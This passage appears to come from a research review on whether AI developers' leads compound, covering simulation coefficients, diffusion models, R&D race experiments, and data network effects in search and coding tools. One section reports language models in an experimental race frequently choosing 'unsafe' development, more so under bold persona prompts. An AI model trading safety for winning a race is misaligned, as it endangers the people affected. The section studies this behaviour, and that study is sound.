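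At that rate the gaps double about once a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio between the blocs. An income lead of 10 percent would grow to 21 percent after one year and 47 percent after two, and after about five and a half years the leading bloc would have 100 times the other's income.

Much weaker feedback can also meet the condition. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, both gaps would shrink at 0.15 a year without feedback, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. Since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, the gaps would grow at 0.13 a year, doubling about every five years, if scarce hardware did not keep them stable.

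### When the leader has to buy more hardware

Hardware would not stay plentiful for long in either case. If the flywheel ran at full speed, reinvested income would give the leader a hardware lead only about a fifth as large as its deployment lead.

Once hardware is scarce, it limits both what the leader learns and what it earns. Hold the hardware gap at 1. The technology gap again settles at β/|λx|, so the income gap is 1 + β/|λx|. Reinvestment adds μ times that amount to the hardware gap each year, while the follower's catching up removes |λh|. The lead grows when

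μ(1 + β/|λx|) > |λh|.

For a negative λx, this is the same as the condition in RAND's report, βμ > λx(λh + μ). It contains neither ρ nor λz, because the leader already wants to deploy more AI than it can run, so wanting to deploy even more makes no difference.

In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2. The left side is 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55, so the lead still grows, but its growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.15 a year. An income lead of 10 percent would take about 25 years to become 100-fold. In the stable-gap case, μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15, so the left side is 0.117 and the lead shrinks. It shrinks at only about 0.02 a year, so half of it would remain after 32 years.

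The coefficients of the four cases in RAND's report imply these growth rates:

| Case | λx | β | ρ | μ | Growth rate if hardware were plentiful | Growth rate with the hardware that income pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
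| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the last case, the technology gap widens on its own, and reinvestment is strong enough for hardware to keep up. The flywheel eventually grows about as fast, even though its technology gap would shrink without data feedback.

### Results of 4,000 runs

Because nobody knows the true coefficients, Sytsma drew each one uniformly at random from its range and simulated 20 years of competition. The simulation ran 500 times for each combination of capital (fast or slow) and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months).

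| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lead shrinks in the long run | 844 | 21% |
| The lead grows but doesn't reach 100-fold in 20 years | 1,132 | 28% |
| 100-fold lead, with self-reinforcing technology | 1,942 | 49% |
| 100-fold lead through hardware reinvestment | 80 | 2% |
| 100-fold lead through the deployment loop alone | 2 | 0.05% |

In total, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap in income. For two blocs that start level to end up that far apart in 20 years, one must outgrow the other by about 26 percentage points a year. The average lead in the second row was only about 30 percent after 20 years. A lead can therefore count as a decisive economic advantage even when it is much smaller than most people would call decisive.

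The lead eventually shrank in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whatever the length of the head start. With fast capital, however, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs in which the lead reached 100-fold from 46 to 62 percent. In the equations, doubling every gap also doubles every yearly change once the head start is over, so a larger initial lead reaches 100-fold sooner, but only the coefficients determine whether it grows.

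A lead also took longer to reach 100-fold without self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma's summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 14.5 years without the technology and 10 years with it.

These percentages are shares of the sampled coefficient combinations, not probabilities. Half of those combinations reached 100-fold, but someone who chose different ranges for the coefficients would get a different share.

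### How much depends on self-reinforcing technology

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains why a positive λx has such a strong effect. If growth speeds up as an economy advances, the leading country grows faster than the others, so its lead keeps widening.

In the simulations, λx could take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws were positive. Within the sampled ranges, a positive λx makes the lead grow whatever the other coefficients are. The lead reached 100-fold in 1,942 (78 percent) of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, but in only 82 (about 5 percent) of the roughly 1,500 others. The main result therefore depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. If the upper limit had been 0.10, only a quarter of draws would have been positive.

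The upper limit comes from a rough calculation. AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research made progress four times as fast, it would add another 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this improves the leader's technology in general and that a quarter of that improvement remains after the follower copies the rest. That leaves 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

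The calculation assumes that only the leader ever automates its research. It also seems to treat a fixed speed as a compounding rate. Its result is the amount by which the technology gap widens each year, whatever the gap's size, but λx is multiplied by the gap, so a λx of 0.5 widens a gap of 0.1 by 0.05 a year and a gap of 4 by 2 a year. The two agree only when the gap is about 1, which means the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. A constant push could still produce an enormous lead in 20 years, but it belongs in φ instead of λx, and diffusion could eventually stop the gap from widening.

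Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, provide a separate check on whether λx is positive. They ask when better AI would speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. Of two rivals with the same staff and computing power, the one with better technology pulls further ahead only if AI speeds up research that much, and diffusion makes this harder still.

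They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which suggests that λx was still negative in September 2026. But the estimate is rough, and they think the gain has been rising, so it could cross the threshold.

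Cunningham and colleagues also model a developer that spends its income on computing power and data. Their model has no rival developer, but they use it to show how the different kinds of feedback add up. At 9 percent, research feedback has about 0.6 of the strength needed for acceleration, so feedback through income and data would have to supply the other 0.4. For instance, this would happen if making the AI 1 percent better raised the developer's revenue by 1 percent, and training with 1 percent more computing power and data made the AI 0.4 percent better. They expect these economic effects to work more slowly than the research feedback.

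So a developer could have a self-sustaining loop even if research, data and income were each too weak to sustain one alone. This supports the basic idea of the RAND simulations, though not the high values they allow for λx.

### Why the deployment loop rarely works alone

Only two runs reached a 100-fold lead through the deployment loop alone. In the summary, Sytsma attributes this to "a very narrow set of conditions", but the condition βρ > λx × λz is not narrow in the sampled ranges. About 86 percent of draws with a negative λx meet it, because βρ averages 0.25, while λx × λz in those draws averages 0.034 and never exceeds 0.108.

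The narrow condition is that hardware must stay plentiful, as the full report partly explains. While the lead grows, reinvested income has to widen the hardware gap at least as fast as the deployment gap widens. If μ, λz and λh are in the middle of their ranges, this is possible only when ρ is below about 0.06, which means better technology hardly increases deployment. Most leads that begin with the deployment loop therefore run into a hardware shortage. Sytsma classifies each run by the loop driving it when it crosses the threshold, so these runs count as driven by hardware reinvestment.

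The two conditions also predict that the lead would shrink in about 5 percent of all runs if hardware were always plentiful and in about 20 percent if it were always scarce. In the simulations it shrank in 21 percent, which suggests that scarce hardware determined the long-run direction of the lead in nearly every run where technology did not reinforce itself.

### How the remaining runs depend on data

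The "hardware reinvestment" condition also depends on data feedback, through β, although its label can suggest that data hardly matter. Without data feedback the condition becomes μ > |λh|, which is never met in the sampled ranges because μ is at most 0.1 and |λh| is at least 0.1. All 82 runs that reached 100-fold without self-reinforcing technology therefore needed data feedback, including the 80 that Sytsma attributes to hardware.

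The lead also grows only if learning from experience is strong. With the other coefficients in the middle of their ranges, β has to be above about 0.53. At that value, a leader that ran 10 percent more AI than its rival would improve its technology by about 5 percentage points a year more from the extra experience alone.

Sytsma chose wide ranges for β and ρ, and acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for them. When hardware is scarce, the lead grows in about 47 percent of draws with a negative λx, but that share would fall to about 7 percent if β ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1.

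The range for reinvestment could bias the result in the other direction. Sytsma bases μ on the share of a bloc's income that might go into AI infrastructure, from a few tenths of a percent today to 10 percent in a wartime-style effort. But that share doesn't determine how quickly a gap in income becomes a gap in hardware.

Suppose both blocs always spend 1 percent of their income on hardware, and a tenth of their hardware wears out each year. If the leader's income rises to 10 percent above the follower's, its lead in hardware also moves towards 10 percent, closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each year. Here μ is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if both blocs spent 5 percent of their income. μ depends on how quickly hardware wears out, because that determines how quickly new spending replaces the old stock.

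RAND's report uses this rule for ordinary capital when investment is slow. If hardware also followed it and only wear shrank a hardware gap, μ would equal |λh|, and any data feedback would make the lead grow. Diffusion of hardware expertise would increase |λh| and could still allow the follower to catch up.

Even then, the result depends on AGI replacing all human labour, so that a bloc with twice the hardware can earn twice as much. An appendix to the report relaxes this assumption. When AI supplies half of a bloc's effective labour, 10 percent more AI increases that labour by only about 5 percent. Hardware and deployment gaps then affect income less, at least until AI does most of the work.

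### What a fixed investment rule leaves out

The RAND model includes data feedback and reinvested income, but a reinvestment rule sets investment, so the follower never chooses its best response. It can't choose to give up when its chance of winning becomes small, or to invest more when one large effort might put it ahead. Nor can the leader choose to invest less when it already earns most of what it could.

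The results are also a limited guide to competition between companies because the players are blocs. A company that falls behind may still raise money from investors who expect it to recover, but in the RAND model only income adds to the hardware gap once the head start is over. Companies also compete for the same customers, so in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model every user who joins the leader leaves the follower with less data. Each bloc in the RAND model learns from its own economy, and the leader can deploy more AI without taking users from the follower. The simulations could therefore understate how quickly a market tips.

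The follower's catch-up rate is also constant. With a λx of −0.2, the follower closes about a fifth of the technology gap each year, whether the leader is 10 percent ahead or 100 times ahead. In reality, a follower that is far behind may have more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if this rate rose with the gap, some leads that grow forever under a constant rate would level off at a large but finite size.

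For example, suppose a small lead grows at 0.15 a year, as in the flywheel case, and the rate of catching up rises by 0.05 for each unit of the gap. The lead stops growing when the gap reaches 3, which puts the leader about 20 times ahead.

### When diffusion leaves a finite lead

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), diffusion can limit a lead even though its strength is constant. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version, its research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap changes each month by

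ν − a − δG.

The gap stops changing when this is zero, so the steady gap is

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

Suppose capability is measured in points. Each month, the leader gains 5 points, the follower's own research adds 1, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap. The steady gap is then (5 − 1)/0.1 = 40 points, because the follower gains 4 points a month from diffusion and 1 from its own research, which matches the leader's 5. A larger gap would shrink because the follower would have more to learn from the leader, and a smaller gap would widen.

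If the leader slows to 2 points a month, the steady gap falls to 10 points and the leader stays ahead. But if it slows to half a point a month, it gains less than the follower gains from its own research, so the follower eventually overtakes it. Starting from a 40-point gap, that takes about 22 months.

The model also gives the time the follower needs to catch up if the leader stops completely. The gap then shrinks by a + δG each month. Starting from a gap of G₀, after t months it is

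(G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ,

which reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ.

With a gap of 40 points, the follower catches up after ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 months. Before the leader stopped, the follower was 8 months behind (40 points at 5 points a month). Catching up takes twice as long because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, and by the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

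Gan applies this to a follower that is 6 months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. In a version where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, diffusion must close about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Both times come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the 81 percent isn't a measurement. In the simple version, if catching up still took 12 months, diffusion's share would be 94 percent for an initial lag of 4 months and 58 percent for a lag of 8 months.

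A follower that gets most of its speed from copying is in a weaker position than its lag suggests. If it kept pace through its own research alone, it would catch up in 6 months instead of 12. But the leader's advantage in time shrinks as computing power grows, because the follower's own research gets faster. If both sides stopped for two years, the capability gap would stay the same, but a follower that then resumed alone would need only 5.7 months to close it.

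The gap equation in the simple version of Gan's model is the same as RAND's technology equation with φ = ν − a, λx = −δ and β = 0. Diffusion removes a constant fraction of the gap in both models. But in Gan's simple version, the leader's speed doesn't increase with its lead, so the lead stays finite.

In the example with a 40-point gap, suppose that every 10 points of lead bring in extra users and data that make the leader half a point a month faster. This data feedback offsets half of the diffusion effect, reducing it from 10 to 5 percent of the gap per month, so the steady gap doubles to 80 points. If every 10 points of lead made the leader a full point a month faster, feedback would cancel diffusion and the gap would widen indefinitely. Data feedback slightly weaker than diffusion can therefore produce a very large but limited lead, while slightly stronger feedback removes the limit.

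Computing power again grows at a fixed rate in Gan's model, so the rivals, unlike RAND's blocs, don't reinvest their income. Gan notes that endogenous investment could change how long the follower takes to catch up. The leader might use the income from its lead to buy more hardware, as in the RAND simulations, or the follower might spend more while the leader is stopped and catch up sooner.

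## Laboratory experiments on how people behave when ahead or behind

In theory, rivals spend most when they are level, and a follower that falls far enough behind gives up. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, where they choose the gap between two players and pay them according to how well they do.

### Whether followers give up

Kassab and Xie recruited 94 people to play 470 two-player patent races. A player needed 16 points of knowledge to win. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2, or sprint by buying two for 0.8. If both players invested, each also learned one point from the other. The prize was 20, worth five Canadian dollars.

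A player at least two points behind should quit, as in the race with hidden progress described by Fudenberg and colleagues. Most followers who were two points behind sprinted instead.

| Gap between players | Follower invests nothing | Follower sprints | Leader sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Followers who were five or more points behind invested nothing about 94 percent of the time. On average, tied players bought about 1.7 points a round, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. Leaders invested more than followers, as the theory predicts, but followers took longer than predicted to become discouraged.

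Their persistence rarely won them the race. Players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In the longer races, pairs that started two points apart lost a fifth of what they could have earned together, although in theory they should have lost nothing. Players came closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so inexperience probably explains some of the chasing. But AI developers don't get several practice races, so the players' early behaviour may be the better guide to how developers would act.

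Older experiments disagree about whether leaders spend more. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which leaders work harder than followers even though progress depends partly on luck. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with repeated prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether competition continues or one player becomes entrenched as leader. Participants reacted to the rules much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions one player became entrenched. In a 2008 version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues also report that investment was highest when rivals were close.

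Kassab and Xie describe another experiment, by Silipo (2005), in which players could cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If AI developers behaved the same way, an agreement to slow down would be most fragile when AGI seemed near.

### How a price war affects each side

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the step-by-step theory of innovation. In each round, one member of a pair could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 20 percent chance cost 24 points and a 40 percent chance cost 96. The player ahead earned 200 points a round and the player behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each if competition was gentle and nothing in a price war.

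The first experiment had 86 participants. A computer chose at random whether a pair started level or one step apart, so the researchers could measure the effect of position without confusing it with the kind of person who tends to fall behind. Their results imply roughly these average purchases in the first round:

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Level, gentle competition | Level, price war | Behind, gentle competition | Behind, price war |
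|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 38% | 30% | 24% |
| 80% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 15% |

A price war made level players invest more and followers invest less. The effect on followers was smaller when the game was likely to continue, probably because catching up also gave them a chance to pull ahead later. In the short price war, a follower who caught up earned nothing that round and the game would probably end there, so investing was almost pointless. Followers still bought a 15 percent chance of catching up on average, which is another sign that people invest too much in catching up.

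In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds. When a price war replaced gentle competition, the share of time that pairs spent level fell by about 10 percentage points. Progress was also faster, with the better player finishing at 13.5 technology steps instead of 11.7. These results support the earlier argument that a price war among AI developers may not keep the market open. The first experiment can't show whether leaders outspend followers, because leaders weren't allowed to invest.

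### Catching up by taking risks

Followers in these experiments could improve their chances of catching up only by spending more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let followers take risks instead. They recruited people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant represented a company in a race against one other participant.

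In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice adds 1 to a player's progress and an unsafe choice adds 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player with more progress at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

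Players also earn a little in each round. If both choose safe, they get 1 point each, and if both choose unsafe, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player gets 0.6.

Only the winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

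Suppose the maximum is 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds:

| Round | Leader chooses | Follower chooses | Leader's progress | Follower's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The follower wins by half a step. It chose unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its chance of a setback is 36 percent. It has 108.4 points including the prize, or about 69 on average after allowing for the risk of a setback. If it had kept choosing safe, it would have lost the race and finished with 4.2 points.

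The leader could have prevented this by choosing unsafe every time, which would have kept it a full step ahead. The follower would then have lost, but the risks it took would not have harmed it. A follower in this game therefore has a strong incentive to be reckless. If a catastrophe would harm both players, the follower would have more reason to be cautious, because losing would not protect it.

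When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the loser can earn more on average than the winner. Suppose one player always chooses unsafe, while the other starts safe and then copies its rival's previous choice. The second player stays half a step behind and loses, but earns 16.6 points on average, compared with 11.8 for the winner.

### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which participants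 chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time.

The findings about rivals and race position are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the main predictions had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance, so they need testing in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. Suppose a player is tied with the rival, chose safe in the last round, and would now choose unsafe half the time if the rival had also chosen safe. If the rival had chosen unsafe, the estimated chance rises to about 65 percent. The effect was less than half as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a regression that allowed some pairs to be more reckless overall.

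The evidence about falling behind is weaker. If both players chose safe in the last round, being a full step behind raises a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 57 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out what players did in the first round. Among players whose own last choice was unsafe, those ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

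This game also makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead or behind from players' habits. Every unsafe choice adds the same extra half step, so the leader is always the player who has chosen unsafe more often. Habitually reckless players tend to be ahead and to stay reckless, which could hide any tendency for a lead to make people more careful. A new experiment could avoid this by assigning head starts at random, as Aghion and colleagues did.

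People may also behave differently with £2 at stake than company managers would with billions. The players choose only how much risk to take, so the game can't show whether a follower would cut its budget.

None of these experiments includes data feedback. An unsafe choice adds 1.5 steps for leaders and followers alike, and a point in the patent race costs the same for both. Aghion and colleagues even gave followers an extra 30 percent chance of advancing for free, to represent imitation. Followers might give up sooner if the leader's progress kept getting cheaper, but these experiments can't show how much sooner.

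### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

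Players with similar averages could still play differently. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice. When predicting people, it relied most on the rival's previous choice, which accounted for 48 percent of the weight in its predictions. That share was 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, the model closest to people.

People also varied more than GPT-5-nano. A clustering program sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly safe patterns.

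Some language models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. An evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts a similar pattern. In its main version, unsafe choices fall from 99 percent at the lowest risk to 2 percent at the highest.

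It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs.

Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive running their company was very cautious, very willing to take risks, or somewhere in between. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

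Instructions also changed how GPT-5-nano responded to its position in races with three to five players. Without a description of the executive, it chose unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, the figures were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because a model that often chooses unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano, which, without a description, chose unsafe 84 percent of the time when leading and 87 percent when last.

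## Measurements of how much users' data improve a product

In the laboratory races, progress cost the leader and the follower the same, so researchers have to study real products to find out whether users' data make a leader's progress cheaper or faster. They know most about search engines, which record what people search for and which results they click. A search engine can use those clicks to choose better results for the next person who enters the same query.

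### Common and rare searches

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of click data affected the quality of results from Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using the same algorithm with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1 percent of its records to all of them. For 493 of the queries, people rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine they came from.

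For popular queries, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped rising once it used about 20 percent of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Rare queries, which Cliqz's users typically searched for about once a week, made up 74 percent of the traffic.

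Whether a query is rare depends on the size of the search engine. If an engine has 1,000 times as many users as Cliqz, a query that Cliqz receives once a week might reach the larger engine 1,000 times a week. The larger engine can therefore be on the flat part of the learning curve for that query while Cliqz is still on the steep part.

Klein and colleagues think their experiment understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. But their method could also overstate it for rare queries. To simulate having 90 percent of the data, they multiplied the number of clicks on each result by 0.9 and rounded down. A result with one click therefore ended up with none, although deleting a random tenth of the data would usually have kept that click. Some of the improvement between 90 and 100 percent of the data may come from this rounding.

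A follower may also be able to adapt to losing data. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment in China in which a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's suggestions for completing a query. The smaller engine could adjust its algorithm, and the click rate on its own suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

### The learning curve of a search engine

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated a learning function for Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each query accumulated.

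Click rates can change for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, the first people to search for a news story may be more curious than those who search a week later. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only click-rate changes that they could attribute to Bing ranking a different result first.

They found that the click rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. Their estimated formula gives these values:

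| Earlier searches for the same query | Total rise in click rate since the first search | Average rise per extra search, since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 0.017 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 0.002 points |
| 10,000 | 6.7 points | 0.0002 points |

The curve never flattens completely, but each improvement of similar size takes about ten times as many searches as the last. It falls between the two curves in the earlier example from Hagiu and Wright's model, one that stopped rising and one that rose at a constant rate.

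On a logarithmic curve, a fixed lead in data matters less as both firms collect more. An extra 1,000 searches are worth 4.7 points against a rival with only one search, 0.6 points against a rival with 1,000, and 0.1 points against a rival with 10,000. But a leader that keeps ten times as many users also keeps about ten times as much data, so its advantage doesn't shrink. To narrow the gap, a follower's data must grow by a larger percentage than the leader's.

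Other estimates from search are similar in size. The formula gives a rise of 6.1 points between the first search and the 5,000th. Allcott and colleagues estimate a rise of 3 to 5 points from Schaefer and Sapi's study of Yahoo.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had Google's data. In their simulation of this change, Google's share of desktop searches stays at 88.9 percent, and the average user gains about one cent a year.

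Data makes a lead grow only if a better product also attracts more users, and this second link appears to be weak in search. Allcott and colleagues tested it in an experiment with 2,354 internet users in the United States, whose searches they recorded through a browser extension. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks and reversed the order of Bing's results for a random subset of them. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points.

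Habit and unfamiliarity seem to matter more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent switched to Bing. Yet of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept using it afterwards, often because it was better than they had expected. If all users paid attention and knew how good both engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent. A large part of Google's lead therefore comes from habit and unfamiliarity, which can be mistaken for a data network effect because they also keep users with the biggest firm.

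Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data speculative. They estimated the curve from new queries and extended it to popular ones. In their main estimate, they assume that Bing learns nothing about one query from searches for another, but they found similar results when they allowed for such learning.

Their result is consistent with the Cliqz experiment because Bing was already a large search engine, much closer to Google on the curve. A newcomer with almost no data would gain more from Google's records, though it would still have to persuade people to try it.

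Both teams had ties to interested parties. Three members of Allcott's team had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Jens Prüfer, a member of Klein's team, had helped develop the model in which data tip a market towards one firm.

### Knowing the user as well as the query

Search engines learn both across users and within users. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, studied whether one kind of learning strengthens the other. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010, made by about 29 million users and covering 67,000 queries. They measured quality by the share of searches that ended with a click on the top result.

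Schaefer and Sapi compared queries from users with long search histories to queries from users with short ones. Among queries that started with a quality of 25 percent and received 10,000 searches during the month, quality rose by about 8 points when histories were long and 4.8 points when they were short. The difference in length was small, with long histories averaging about 4.8 recorded searches per user and short ones 2.8. Their explanation is that a click is more informative when the search engine knows what else the person likes, because it can then recommend the same result to similar people.

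This suggests that within-user and across-user learning can strengthen each other. The published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), warns that studies that ignore this may underestimate a large firm's advantage. A large firm gets more searches for each query, and it may also know more about the people searching.

The evidence is observational, however. Yahoo didn't assign users to queries at random, and frequent users may search for things that are easier to learn about. Schaefer and Sapi mention a study by Chiou and Tucker, who found no sign that search results got worse when search engines kept personal data for a shorter time. Schaefer and Sapi consider their own measure of quality more precise.

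### Sales forecasts at Amazon

Data about one product don't always help a firm forecast sales of another. Bajari and co-authors studied Amazon's sales forecasts. According to Schaefer and Sapi's summary, forecasts for a product improved as Amazon observed it for longer, but by less and less, and observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference.

This matters for Prüfer and Schottmüller's domino effect, in which a firm uses data from one market to take over another. If years of data on one kind of kettle don't help Amazon forecast sales of another, a data lead may be limited to the task that produced the data. The equivalent question for an AI developer is whether a million conversations about cooking help a model write better software.

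### How language models learn from their users

The developer of a language model can turn users' behaviour into training examples in several ways.

The simplest way to improve a model with users' data is to ask users for ratings. If they give one answer a thumbs up and another a thumbs down, the developer can train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The developer can learn from a rating that an answer was bad, but not what a good one would have been.

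A correction contains more information because it shows what the model should have written, as when a programmer changes a suggested line of code. Conversation logs can contain similar clues, as when a user rephrases a question because the first answer missed the point. An AI agent that completes a task in many steps leaves a record of what it did and whether the user kept the result. But if the task takes days, it can be hard to tell which step caused the success or failure.

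*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that learns from programmers' corrections to the code it suggests as they type. The system records the code before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer has finished working in the gap between them. It treats whatever the programmer leaves there as the correct answer to the original request.

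That answer is often too long because the programmer may have written several more lines before moving on, so a second language model cuts it down to what would have been useful as a single suggestion. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. The training data also include cases where the right response was to suggest nothing.

Over five months, the share of AI suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. The share of all code that came from the AI rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. Part of the higher acceptance rate may therefore come from the model learning to withhold unhelpful suggestions.

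Although the new model had learned from Tencent's staff, it also helped programmers outside the company. Their acceptance rate was 37.6 percent, compared with 25.0 percent with the old model. This is across-user learning, since one group's corrections improved the product for another.

### More data or better use of them

In the Echo results, the main training set stayed at 50,000 examples throughout the five months, even though the product had more than 10,000 daily users, so the results are not a learning curve. The improvement came from better ways of extracting, trimming and selecting the examples, which fits Varian's argument that learning takes deliberate investment.

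The product's users made an average of 273 requests each per day, or at least 2.7 million in total, so 50,000 examples is less than 2 percent of one day's requests. Many requests don't produce a usable example, but even if only one in a hundred did, a rival with 1,000 equally active users could collect 50,000 examples in about 18 days. A newcomer may therefore need good engineers more than a large number of users, at least to get this far.

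Further improvement may require more users. In a separate test on Python code, Dong, Liang and colleagues increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The model's suggestions kept getting closer to a set of reference answers, with some irregular results and no sign of a plateau. The test didn't involve live users, so it doesn't measure how much more code they would have accepted. The data also increased less than sevenfold, and on a logarithmic curve like Bing's, performance would still be rising over that range.

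They argue that this process gives a widely used product a lasting advantage, because a better model attracts more users, who supply more corrections. They measured how much corrections improve the model, but not whether the improvement attracted more users. In search, the effect of quality on user numbers was the weaker of these two links. It may be stronger for programmers than for people who search the web, since programmers use the product all day and see every bad suggestion.

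### Memory that belongs to one user

An assistant's memory of its user's projects and preferences is a form of within-user learning, and it creates a switching cost. In *The Memory Wars* (2025), Brcic argues that this memory will be an unusually strong reason to stay with one provider. He calls it "Network Effect 2.0" and suggests that its value grows faster than the amount an assistant remembers.

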